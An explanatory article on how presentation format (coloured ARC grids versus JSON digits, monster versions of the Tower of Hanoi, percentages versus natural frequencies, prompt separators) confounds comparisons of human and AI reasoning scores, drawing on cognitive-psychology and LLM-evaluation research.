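# How Input Format Affects Comparisons of Human and AI Reasoning

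## What does it mean to give the same problem in a different format?

Researchers often judge how well an AI model reasons by comparing its scores with people's scores on the same problems. Every problem has to be presented in some format, such as a picture, digits in a text file, symbols, a paragraph of prose, or a story. In many published comparisons, the people received one format and the models another, so the difference in scores combines any difference in reasoning ability with the effect of the format.

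A small puzzle shows how different two formats of one problem can look. It has two worked examples and a test. In the first example a 3×3 grid is black except for a blue square in the middle of the top row, and in the answer beside it the whole middle column is blue. In the second example the only coloured square is red, at the left end of the middle row, and in the answer the whole left column is red. The test grid has one green square, in the bottom right corner. (The right-hand column should turn green.) With 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green, the same puzzle is a set of digit grids:

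```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 1 0     0 1 0      0 0 0     2 0 0      0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 1 0      2 0 0  →  2 0 0      0 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 1 0      0 0 0     2 0 0      0 0 3
```

And here it is in JSON, a plain-text notation in which programs store and exchange data:

```
{ "train": [ { "input": [ [ 0, 1, 0 ], [ 0, 0, 0 ], [ 0, 0, 0 ] ],
"output": [ [ 0, 1, 0 ], [ 0, 1, 0 ], [ 0, 1, 0 ] ] }, { "input":
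[ [ 0, 0, 0 ], [ 2, 0, 0 ], [ 0, 0, 0 ] ], "output": [ [ 2, 0, 0 ],
[ 2, 0, 0 ], [ 2, 0, 0 ] ] } ], "test": [ { "input": [ [ 0, 0, 0 ],
[ 0, 0, 0 ], [ 0, 0, 3 ] ] } ] }
```

People usually get the coloured picture. Models usually get the digits, as JSON or something close to it.

The puzzle imitates the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). An ARC task has a few example pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and usually one more input, for which the solver must build the output grid from scratch, including its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten symbols. The solver has three tries, and every cell must be correct. The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but is harder for AI, while *ARC-AGI-3*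 (2026) replaces the static puzzles with turn-based environments that the solver has to explore without instructions.

The coloured and integer versions of an ARC grid both represent the same grid accurately. Chollet defined it as a grid of symbols and treated colour as the usual way to display them. According to the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, the native form of a task is a list of integers. A viewer program turns the integers into colours for people, and the choice of colour for each integer is arbitrary. A language model reads the list as a sequence of tokens, the units of text (often a word fragment or a digit) into which software splits its input. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it could take the test from the picture as people do, but *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike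 Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all ARC evaluations use the same integer encoding.

### Isomorphs and two kinds of equivalence

Two problems are isomorphs when their states and legal moves match one for one, so a solution to either translates directly into a solution to the other. One isomorph can still be harder than another, and the classic demonstration of this with people uses versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

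By 1978, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, had terms for two ways in which representations can be equivalent. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) gave the definitions that later writers cite. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the information in the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A table of x and y coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent, at least for people, who see a peak or a smooth curve at once in the graph but hardly at all in the table.

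Larkin and Simon divided the work of solving a problem into search, recognition and inference, and expected format to matter most for the first two. Search means finding the pieces of information that belong together. In a diagram those pieces often sit side by side, whereas in a list they may be far apart. The column puzzle has exactly this property. Written out row by row, horizontal neighbours are one place apart in the sequence, but vertical neighbours are a full row apart, which is three places in a 3×3 grid and thirty in a 30×30 one. A column that a person sees as a single stripe is, in the text, a set of digits at regular intervals. (Whether that distance costs a language model anything is an empirical matter, since a model does not have to scan a list from top to bottom.)

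Recognition depends on the patterns a solver has learned. Larkin and Simon give the example of a reader who is fluent in Russian written in Cyrillic and English written in Roman letters, but struggles with Russian written in Roman letters. Practice would presumably remove the difficulty, but the reader would have to learn a new set of patterns despite already knowing the language and the letters.

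How hard a format is therefore depends on who is using it. Larkin and Simon already tied ease and speed to the operations a solver has available. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, goes further and argues that Simon's method always compares representations together with a particular way of using them. His example is a university that shelves its student files by number, then switches to shelving them by name. The files hold the same information, but finding Jane Doe's without her number takes a long search under the old system and a short one under the new. An archivist who kept the files shelved by number but added an index of names could also find hers quickly.

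A format effect is the change in one solver's score when only the encoding format changes. It therefore depends on both the solver and the two formats being compared. Pictures and digits could be close to computationally equivalent for one solver and far from equivalent for another, and we couldn't tell which is true of a given solver by examining the puzzle alone.

Replacing the colours in an ARC puzzle with digits loses no information, but digits have properties that colours lack. For example, 8 is even and larger than 3. Beger and colleagues found rules in models' outputs that depended on the numerical size of the colour codes, which a person looking at red and blue squares could not notice.

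### Number scrabble

Simon's own example of an isomorph is a game called number scrabble. Two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, and neither may pick a number that has gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to exactly 15 wins. Most people do not recognise the game, although they have played it since childhood. Arrange the nine numbers in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

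| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals of this square. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking a cell, and reaching 15 is the same as completing a line, so the game is noughts and crosses. The 5 is in the centre and belongs to four winning sets, the even numbers are in the corners and belong to three each, and the other odd numbers are in the middle of the sides and belong to two each.

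Suppose Ann picks 2, Ben picks 7 and Ann picks 4. Ann could now win with 9, since 2 + 4 + 9 = 15, so Ben takes it. Ann then picks 8. This gives her two ways to win, because 5 would complete 2 + 5 + 8 and 3 would complete 4 + 3 + 8, and Ben can block only one of them. On the square, Ann holds three corners with two open lines between them, a trap that practised players spot at a glance. With only the numbers, she has to subtract the sum of each pair she holds from 15 and check whether the result is still available.

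Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) measured the extra difficulty in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*. Ninety undergraduates played against a computer that always moved first, until they achieved ten draws in a row. Thirty began with the line version, thirty with the number version, and thirty with a version in which a player won by taking three large circles that all contained a small circle of the same colour. The same program ran all three games, and in each, students could avoid losing only by taking two "even numbers" (two corners, in the line version) with their first two moves. Students needed significantly more games to reach ten straight draws with numbers than with colours. They needed fewer still with lines, though the difference between lines and colours was only marginally significant.

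Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what a player can see. In the line version, a player can see how many lines pass through each circle and that the four corners are alike. In the number version, a player who wanted to know how good the number 6 is would have to add it mentally to every possible pair of other numbers. The number version also changed what the students learned. More of them got their ten draws by repeating one fixed sequence of moves, and their written reports gave no sign that they had noticed the even numbers were interchangeable.

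### What a mismatched comparison measures

A confound is a second difference between two groups that could explain a difference in their scores. If people see images and models read text, format is a confound, and a line of algebra shows where it enters. Write H(image) for people's score from images, H(text) for their score from text, and M(text) for the model's score from text. Adding and subtracting H(text) gives

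**H(image) − M(text) = [H(image) − H(text)] + [H(text) − M(text)]**

The left-hand side is the gap that a mismatched study reports. The first bracket is the effect of format on people. Only the second bracket compares people and the model on the same material.

ConceptARC is a set of 480 simpler ARC-style tasks built around 16 basic concepts. In the study by Beger and colleagues, people scored 73% on these tasks from images, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 77.1% from text at its medium effort setting. If people would also have scored 73% from text, the format effect is zero and the model really is 4.1 points ahead. If they would have scored 50% from text, the format effect is 23 points and the model is 27.1 points ahead of people when both work from text. The published scores are equally consistent with both possibilities.

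Studies usually don't measure H(text), human performance on the text version. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might fall back on some of the models' shortcuts if they had to work from text, and add that nobody had tested this. In their study, the output formats also differed: human participants built the answer in a graphical editor, while the models had to write a matrix of integers.

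One can also split the gap through the model's score on images:

**H(image) − M(text) = [H(image) − M(image)] + [M(image) − M(text)]**

Here the first bracket compares people with the model on pictures, and the second measures how format affects the model's score. The two splits give the same gap between people and models only if changing the format moves both scores by the same amount. Otherwise, the gap on these puzzles depends on the format, and quoting a single number for it means choosing a format.

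The human baseline, meaning the human score with which a model's score is compared, also depends on who took part. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks scored 97% and 98%. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% on the somewhat easier public evaluation set. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore below "human level" by the first standard and above it by the second. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can do the tasks, but not that a typical person would get them all right.

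### Performance, competence and the claim of fairness

Psychologists separate performance, the score a subject obtains, from competence, the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. The students who memorised one sequence of moves in number scrabble got ten draws, the same as those who understood the symmetry, so their score overstated their competence. A score can also understate competence when a solver could have done the reasoning but reads the format badly.

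Chollet designed ARC with competence in mind, and one of its stated goals was to "enable a fair general intelligence comparison between humans and machines". To make the comparison fair, he tried to equalise what solvers bring to the test. The tasks were meant to be new to everyone, come with few examples, and require no prior knowledge beyond a short list of basics that people have very early in life, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He acknowledged that nobody had yet established the test's validity and that the list of basics might be wrong. He arguably should have listed format as a weakness too, because the first item on his list of basics is the ability to divide a grid into objects by colour and contiguity, which a coloured picture makes easy for a person but a string of digits does not.

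Once language models began to attempt ARC, some critics complained that the comparison was unfair and that people should also have to work from the JSON, without a picture. *Beating ARC the hard way*, a blog post that an OpenAI employee wrote in December 2024 on the day the company announced o3's ARC score, shows one task both as a picture and as JSON. Its author guesses, without data, that clever programmers would eventually solve the JSON version and that most people would not. The guess shows how much the interpretation of a model's score depends on H(text). A low H(text) was an excuse for models when they scored badly, but it made o3's high score more impressive, as the post concludes.

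Whether two formats are computationally equivalent depends on the solver. A common reply to the complaint is that JSON is no harder in itself and that human brains happen to be tuned for pictures. That seems to me an accurate description, but it hardly rebuts the complaint, because it still describes a difference between solvers.

Some models that accept images could describe an ARC grid correctly and still miss the rule, which suggests that reading the format was not their only problem. The evidence for this was anecdotal at the time.

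Anyone who met the critics' demand would also have to decide what a person may do with the JSON. Larkin and Simon note that a solver can first convert a problem from an awkward format into a more convenient one, but they set that possibility aside to study the formats themselves. A participant with a pencil would probably copy the digits into a grid and shade it in, so the score would measure reasoning from a picture plus the work of drawing it. Without a pencil, the participant would have to hold the grid in memory, and the score would partly measure memory. A model that can run code raises the same difficulty, because it can print or redraw the grid before looking for the rule.

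## How much does format change difficulty for people?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much an awkward format hurts people's performance, mostly with puzzles much simpler than ARC. Their results can't supply the missing H(text), people's score on the text version, for any AI benchmark. But they show that one version of a problem can be many times harder for people than another, and they suggest why.

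### The Tower of Hanoi with monsters

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves discs of different sizes among three pegs to get from one arrangement to another. The solver may move only one disc at a time, may take only the top disc from a peg, and may not place a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, there are just 27 possible arrangements.

John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote this puzzle as stories about a small, a medium and a large monster, who are holding a small, a medium and a large globe. Each monster should end up with the globe of its own size. In "monster move", the monsters pass globes to each other. In "monster change", each monster keeps its globe but can make it larger or smaller. Lewis (1992), in *Why are Situations Hard?*, lists the parts of the three puzzles that correspond, and Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the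 rules of the monster versions. Together they yield this translation:

| Disc puzzle | Monster move | Monster change |
|---|---|---|
| Small, medium, large disc | Large, medium, small globe | Large, medium, small monster |
| Left, middle, right peg | Small, medium, large monster | Small, medium, large size of globe |
| Move a disc to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |
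| Only the top disc on a peg may move | A monster with two globes may pass only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change |
| No disc may go on top of a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster holding a larger one | No globe may become the same size as a larger monster's globe |

The size order is reversed in the monster versions because the piece that nothing can ever block is the largest globe or the largest monster, rather than the smallest disc.

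Suppose the small and medium discs are on the left peg, the large disc is on the right peg, and the solver wants to move the medium disc to the right peg. The small disc is in the way and must first go to the middle peg, because the medium disc could not follow it to the right peg. In monster move, the small monster is holding the large and medium globes, and the large monster is holding the small one. To get the medium globe to the large monster, the small monster must first pass the large globe to the medium monster. In monster change, the large and medium monsters both have small globes, and the small monster has a large one. Before the medium monster can make its globe large, the large monster must change its globe from small to medium. All three solutions are the same two moves, though the last one probably takes the longest to check.

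Hayes and Simon reported in *Psychological Differences Among Problem Isomorphs* (1977) that monster change took people about twice as long to solve as monster move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). The hardest took 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary disc puzzle. Lewis and Spoor (1993), in *Thinking With a Mouse*, cite average solution times of under two minutes for the discs and half an hour for monster change.

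These are differences in time, but a ten-minute limit would turn them into differences in score. Many people who passed the version with discs would fail the one with monsters, even though their planning ability hadn't changed.

### Why the monsters are harder

The versions have the same states and the same shortest solutions, so the extra difficulty must come from what people have to do at each step. Kotovsky and Kushmerick first consider how people check whether a move is legal. In monster move, a solver sometimes has to compare two globes held by the same monster, which is fairly easy. Comparing globes held by different monsters is slower, because the solver has to remember one size while looking at the other. In monster change, the solver has to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with a real one. When experimenters briefly showed people single moves and asked whether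 they were legal, people took longer the more objects they had to picture.

However, the extra seconds per move were far too few to explain the difference in total time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the rest of it by an odd pattern in how people solved the puzzles. People moved slowly for most of the session and ended this phase as far from the goal as they had begun. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, at about the same speed in every version.

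Their explanation is that solvers must plan moves in pairs to make progress, first clearing an obstacle and then making the move they wanted, as in the example above. While the rules still take effort to remember, working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once) has no room for two moves. With practice, the rules take up less of it, and a pair eventually fits. The timing of the last five moves supports this. People typically paused, made two quick moves, paused again, and then made three quick moves. So a little extra effort in checking each move can add a lot of time to the whole solution, because it delays when people can start planning.

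Kotovsky and Kushmerick also built a computer simulation with room for about five items in working memory. Its choices of move correlated with people's at 0.70 on average, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. This is decent evidence that tight memory limits produce human-like wandering, but weaker evidence about why monster change is harder than monster move. The researchers built in part of that difference by setting the simulation's chance of mastering a rule after breaking it at 0.3 in monster change and 0.6 in monster move.

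### Rules that the objects enforce

People solving the Tower of Hanoi on real pegs don't have to remember that only the top disc can move, because the discs underneath are blocked. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) calls this an external rule and tests how much such rules help. Eighteen students each solved three versions of the puzzle, all with the same three rules and a story about a waitress who has to rearrange an order.

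The students had to memorise every rule when the puzzle used oranges on plates. When it used rings, the poles let them remove only the top ring. Cups full of coffee also had to be removed from the top, and putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee. The students solved the coffee version significantly faster than the orange version, with fewer moves and fewer errors. The ring version came in between, though it did not differ significantly from the coffee version. Every error broke a rule that students had to remember rather than one that the objects enforced.

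The cups may also have suggested a strategy. A small cup can't go on top of a larger one, so if all the cups are to end up in the same place, the smallest has to get there first. Students began that way in 16 of 18 games with coffee cups, compared with 11 of 18 with oranges. The lines in noughts and crosses similarly help players see the value of a corner.

Zhang and Norman admit that the coffee rule is only partly physical, since it also relies on everyone knowing that a waitress should not spill coffee in front of a customer. A new format can therefore bring in knowledge from outside the puzzle, and a solver without that knowledge would need the rule spelled out.

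### When people can click, or practise

The ratio of 16 to 1 is not fixed. Lewis and Spoor put the disc puzzle and monster change on a computer screen, where students could move a disc or resize a globe with a mouse. The program allowed illegal moves and checked the solution only at the end. Twenty students worked on screen, while six worked on paper and thought aloud.

Students working on screen solved monster change in about half the time taken by students working on paper. On the disc puzzle, the on-screen students were slower and averaged over 40 moves on a problem that needs seven, while those on paper averaged 10.5. The gap between the easy and hard versions was therefore much smaller on screen than earlier studies had found. However, six people are too few for a good control group. They averaged 42 minutes on monster change, while Lewis and Spoor note that a control group in the 1985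 work averaged 14. Because groups vary that much, the 16 to 1 ratio is best taken as a sign that the effect can be very large.

Lewis and Spoor also dispute the memory explanation. In one of the 1985 experiments, people worked with model monsters whose globes were balloons, which they inflated and deflated through valves. They could always see the current state, yet they averaged 19 minutes. Lewis and Spoor think people struggle to picture what a move would do. People easily imagine an object moving from one place to another, but they have little experience of solid objects that change size on command. Clicking shows the result of a move immediately, while inflating or deflating a balloon through a valve takes time.

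The two accounts are more similar than they sound, since Kotovsky and Kushmerick count an imagined change of size as an extra item in memory, but the accounts differ on what should make the problem easier. If the difficulty were mainly in remembering the current state, the balloons should have removed much of it, and they apparently didn't.

Making moves easier can also make solutions longer. In *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022) gave 129 students 15 minutes each for a four-disc and then a five-disc problem. Some worked on screen. Others kept track of the discs in their heads, with only a static picture and an occasional reminder of the current position. On the five-disc problem, 93% of those on screen finished, against 63% of those working mentally. But among the students who finished, those working mentally used fewer moves.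 They also thought for longer between moves, and students who tried both methods reported more trial and error on screen. In a second experiment, participants recruited online again completed more problems on screen but found shorter solutions when working mentally. The format that makes people look better at this puzzle therefore depends on whether performance is measured by problems solved or by moves used.

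The half-hour averages also come from people who were new to the puzzle. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave each participant twelve problems in each of three versions (discs, monster move, and one about stripping paint), varied the order of the versions, and used a standardised interface. Average times per problem were under 100 seconds in every version. Practice on other versions made people faster at every version except the disc puzzle, where they probably had little room to improve. This reduced the effect of format, but monster move remained the hardest version and the discs the easiest.

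The puzzles were the same, but only two of Gunzelmann and Blessing's 37 participants could accurately describe the similarity. Nayigizente and Richard (2000), in *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem*, trained people on a version in which objects move and then gave them one in which objects change size. The training made no difference on the first attempt and helped only on the third. A person who has mastered a problem in one format may therefore look like a beginner in another, at least for a while.

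### Changing only the symbols

The monster stories change more than the format. They also replace ordinary objects with ones that behave strangely, and people can no longer use what they know about stacks. An evaluator who wants to know the effect of showing the same grid as digits instead of colours needs evidence from smaller changes.

Some small changes don't affect difficulty. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, two groups have to cross a river in a small boat. In the 1970s James Greeno and others replaced the characters with elves and men or other pairs of creatures, and solution times and patterns of moves stayed about the same.

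The cleanest test of re-encoding is another experiment by Zhang and Norman. In every version of the Tower of Hanoi, each object has a fixed rank (which disc it is) and a changeable state (which peg it is on). Zhang and Norman built nine versions, using size, position or colour to show the rank and any of the three to show the state. In one version, students moved three balls of different sizes between three places. In another, they turned each of three cylinders, set one above the other, to show a red, green or yellow side. All nine versions had the same three rules, which students had to memorise, and nearly the same instructions. Thirty-six students each solved three of the versions.

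Students were significantly faster and made fewer errors when position showed either property than when size or colour did. Size and colour did not differ significantly, even though students who saw rank shown by colour had to learn an arbitrary order in which red beats green and green beats yellow. Zhang and Norman tentatively suggest that people use location to tie an object's other features together, so a puzzle that doesn't use location adds a step. The choice of symbols alone affected how hard the puzzle was. The finding about position is relevant to ARC because writing a grid as JSON obscures vertical position.

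The same article reports a tenfold difference in solution time between a puzzle with one rule and a puzzle with three. Most of that difference arises because the three-rule puzzle is a harder problem, though it is easy to misread as a format effect. The added rules remove legal moves and lengthen the shortest solution, so the two puzzles are not isomorphs.

### Letters, numbers and under-age drinkers

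Zhang and Norman also list the Wason selection task among problems whose versions have the same formal structure but differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers disagree, however, about whether the versions of this task do have the same structure.

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, devised the selection task in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must choose which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, since a consonant paired with an even number does not break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 4.

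Now suppose the cards describe people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides show beer, cola, 22 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Griggs and Cox gave Florida students a problem of this kind, and nearly three quarters answered correctly.

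Familiarity might explain much of that. Florida students knew about drinking ages, and Griggs and Cox found that they were not helped by a realistic postage rule that had helped British participants in earlier work. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (1985), Cheng and Holyoak removed the familiar content and kept only the idea of permission. Their rule was that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P. With this rule, 61% of participants chose the right cards, compared with 19% for an ordinary card rule. So people don't need to know the specific rule, but recognising the kind of rule helps them.

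Another objection is that people are answering different questions in the two versions. The letter rule is a claim about four cards and may be false, whereas the drinking rule is a law, which stays in force even when people break it. Stenning and van Lambalgen develop this point in *A Little Logic Goes a Long Way* (2004). If the A turns out to have a 7 on the back, the letter rule is false and there is no reason to turn another card. If the beer drinker turns out to be 15, the other teenager may still be breaking the law, so each has to be checked separately.

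In both versions, the correct cards are the one that meets the rule's condition and the one that fails its requirement, but sharing an answer isn't enough to make the versions isomorphs. Cheng and Holyoak's experiment doesn't settle whether they are, because its abstract rule is still a rule for people to obey. The rise from about 10% to over 70% is real, but it would be a mistake to quote it as the size of a format effect, because it combines the effects of wording and familiarity, and probably of a change in the task.

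### Percentages and counts

Problems about medical tests come closer to a change of format alone. Suppose that 2% of people have a certain disease. A test is positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

**(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%**

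Many people guess something near 90%. But the same facts can also appear as natural frequencies, which are counts of the kind one would get by observing a group of people and sorting them. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of those test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 49 test positive. In all, 67 people test positive and 18 of them have the disease, so the answer is

**18 / (18 + 49) = 18 / 67 ≈ 27%**

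Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the two formats in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), with 60 students and 15 problems. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Later studies found lower scores in both formats. McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 articles in their *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (2017) and estimated about 4% correct with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. The relative improvement is large, but about three quarters of people still answer incorrectly with natural frequencies.

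The two versions of the disease problem are informationally equivalent for the purpose of the question. A reader can calculate every percentage from the counts, and every count from the percentages after choosing a group size. But the versions are not computationally equivalent, because whoever wrote the one with counts had already multiplied 2% by 90%, subtracted 2% from 100%, and multiplied 98% by 5%. The reader only has to do one addition and one division.

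Whole numbers alone don't reduce the calculation. Suppose readers are told that 20 in 1,000 people have the disease, that 900 in 1,000 people with the disease test positive, and that 50 in 1,000 people without it test positive. These are frequencies, but the reader still has to do all the multiplication, and they should not help if Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's argument is right.

Researchers disagree about what else makes counts easier than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that human minds are adapted to counts because people have always learned about risks by seeing cases one at a time. Their critics think counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams and other visual aids improved performance with percentages as well as counts, which is easier to explain if the critics are right.

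## How much does format change difficulty for models, and why?

Some formats are also much harder than others for models, and changes that people would hardly notice can have large effects. Switching the character that separates two examples in a prompt can move a model's score by tens of percentage points. Some of these swings are real differences in difficulty, while others occur because the marking software fails to recognise a correct answer.

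### How a grid becomes tokens

Before a language model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. The list mostly reflects which strings of characters are common, so the tokeniser may not cut the text where a person would. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from chess and chemistry. In FEN, a text notation for chess positions, PP means two white pawns side by side, but models often receive it as one token. In SMILES, a text notation for molecules, a round bracket opens a branch and a square bracket can mark a charged atom, but a tokeniser may combine the two brackets into one token.

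Digits can cause the same problem if nothing separates them. A tokeniser that takes digits three at a time would cut the row 0040500 into 004, 050 and 0, and the model would have to work out that the 4 is the third cell. With a space or comma between cells, each cell normally gets its own token, but the sequence becomes about twice as long.

When a grid is written out row by row, vertical neighbours are a full row apart, and separators also lengthen that gap. In a grid 30 cells wide, the cell below is about 60 tokens away if separators are counted. The distance also changes with the grid's width, so in a task that turns 10-wide inputs into 12-wide outputs, the cell directly below comes ten cells later in the input and twelve cells later in the output.

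Current language models are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on any earlier token through an operation called attention. A model can therefore connect two cells even when they are far apart in the text, but it still has to work out which earlier token represents the cell directly above. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, argue that this places heavy demands on attention. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, read models' attempts at ARC tasks and saw signs of this difficulty. Rules that models derived from text tended to miss patterns running across rows or along diagonals, and could change when rows and columns were swapped, while rules derived from images stayed essentially the same.

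If poor tokenisation caused much of the difficulty, better tokenisation should help. Tang and colleagues re-split the chess notation so that every piece had its own token. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, then answered 54.0% of the chess questions correctly, compared with 54.2% before. This is weaker evidence against the tokenisation account than it looks, because the model had learned chess positions with PP as one token and the new split was unfamiliar to it.

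### The same ARC grids in nine encodings

Wen and colleagues compared nine ways of encoding ARC grids, four as text and five as images. They applied each encoding to one input grid from each of five tasks in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to list the objects in each grid, with their colours and exact positions, but did not have to solve the puzzle.

Each description started with 100 points, and the researchers deducted points for errors in each important feature, such as a dot or a dividing line. The deduction was the number of cells the model had missed or wrongly included, divided by the feature's true size and multiplied by a weight for how much the feature mattered to the puzzle. A model that wrongly included many cells could therefore score below zero, and several did on the hardest grid, a large mosaic with a hole in it. The table separates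 that grid from the other four and includes a tenth encoding, with 24 pixels per cell, which the researchers ran twice.

| Encoding | Average on four grids | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled rows, digits run together | 87.0 | 5.0 |
| Labelled columns, digits run together | 92.5 | 21.7 |
| Rows of digits with spaces | 94.7 | −11.7 |
| JSON | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| Image, 14 pixels per cell | 66.0 | −21.7 |
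| Image, 15 pixels per cell | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Image, 16 pixels per cell | 69.9 | −66.1 |
| Image, 17 pixels per cell | 91.1 | −132.8 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, first run | 72.5 | −32.8 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, second run | 57.8 | 45.0 |
| Image sized for Gemini's 768-pixel tiles | 73.8 | 6.1 |

The mistakes with text were mostly small and fell along the direction in which the grid was written. The model placed a green dot one column too far to the right when the grid was given as labelled rows, and two dots one row too high when it was given as labelled columns. In both cases the label gave one coordinate, and the model had to find the other by counting along an unbroken string of digits. JSON gave the best results even though it has no labels and its commas put vertical neighbours even further apart, so clear separation between cells seems to matter more for locating them than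 the distance between neighbours.

Wen and colleagues attribute most image errors to patches, the small squares into which a vision-language model divides a picture before processing it. The model may report a single cell as a 2×2 block if several cells share a patch, or miscount if one cell spreads over several patches. They recommend about one and a half patches per cell, which is the 24-pixel setting.

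The data are too noisy to support that advice. The two runs at 24 pixels differed by 78 points on the mosaic and by 40 on the easiest grid, and most of the other encodings were run only once. The text encodings also got ten bonus points on the mosaic because their descriptions mentioned its symmetry. Every coloured cell in the images had its coordinates printed on it, so the model did not see the same plain picture as people. The advantage of text over images on the four simpler grids is more believable, because even the worst text encoding beat all but one of the image settings.

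### When a separator changes the score

ARC tasks and the prompts for many other tests include worked examples, which can be laid out in different ways. Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. Accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from Meta. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, also gives their figures for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4. People usually quote the 76-point figure, but the median is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect.

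In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hashes and exclamation marks, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and any of the three could rank first, depending on the character. The 70B version of Llama was no more robust than the 8B version on a test of common sense, with a gap of 40 points compared with 29.1.

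OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, mostly because it scored only 33.0% when the separator was a question mark. Its average over all the separator characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8. The question mark result alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so GPT-4o's accuracy was probably fairly stable with most other separators.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. Researchers often mark answers automatically, by searching the output for an expected pattern or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A new prompt layout often changes the model's wording, and a right answer in unexpected words can then get no credit. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They marked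 the answers with these rigid methods and also with a second language model that judged whether the meaning was right.

The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a school science quiz unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. With rigid marking, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The two kinds of marking gave similarly stable results on a set of mathematics problems, where the automatic marker could recognise equivalent expressions.

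Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found the same cause in a larger experiment, with 140,000 answers from four open models. Mehta asked the same questions with five different sets of instructions for presenting the answer. Between the best and worst instructions, the score of Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, varied by 76 points on average, while that of Qwen-2.5-72B varied by 2.4. When asked for bare JSON, Phi-4 usually put formatting marks in front, so the grading software could read only 2.8% of its answers and its measured accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which would cut off most written reasoning and so put the instructions that asked for reasoning first at a disadvantage.

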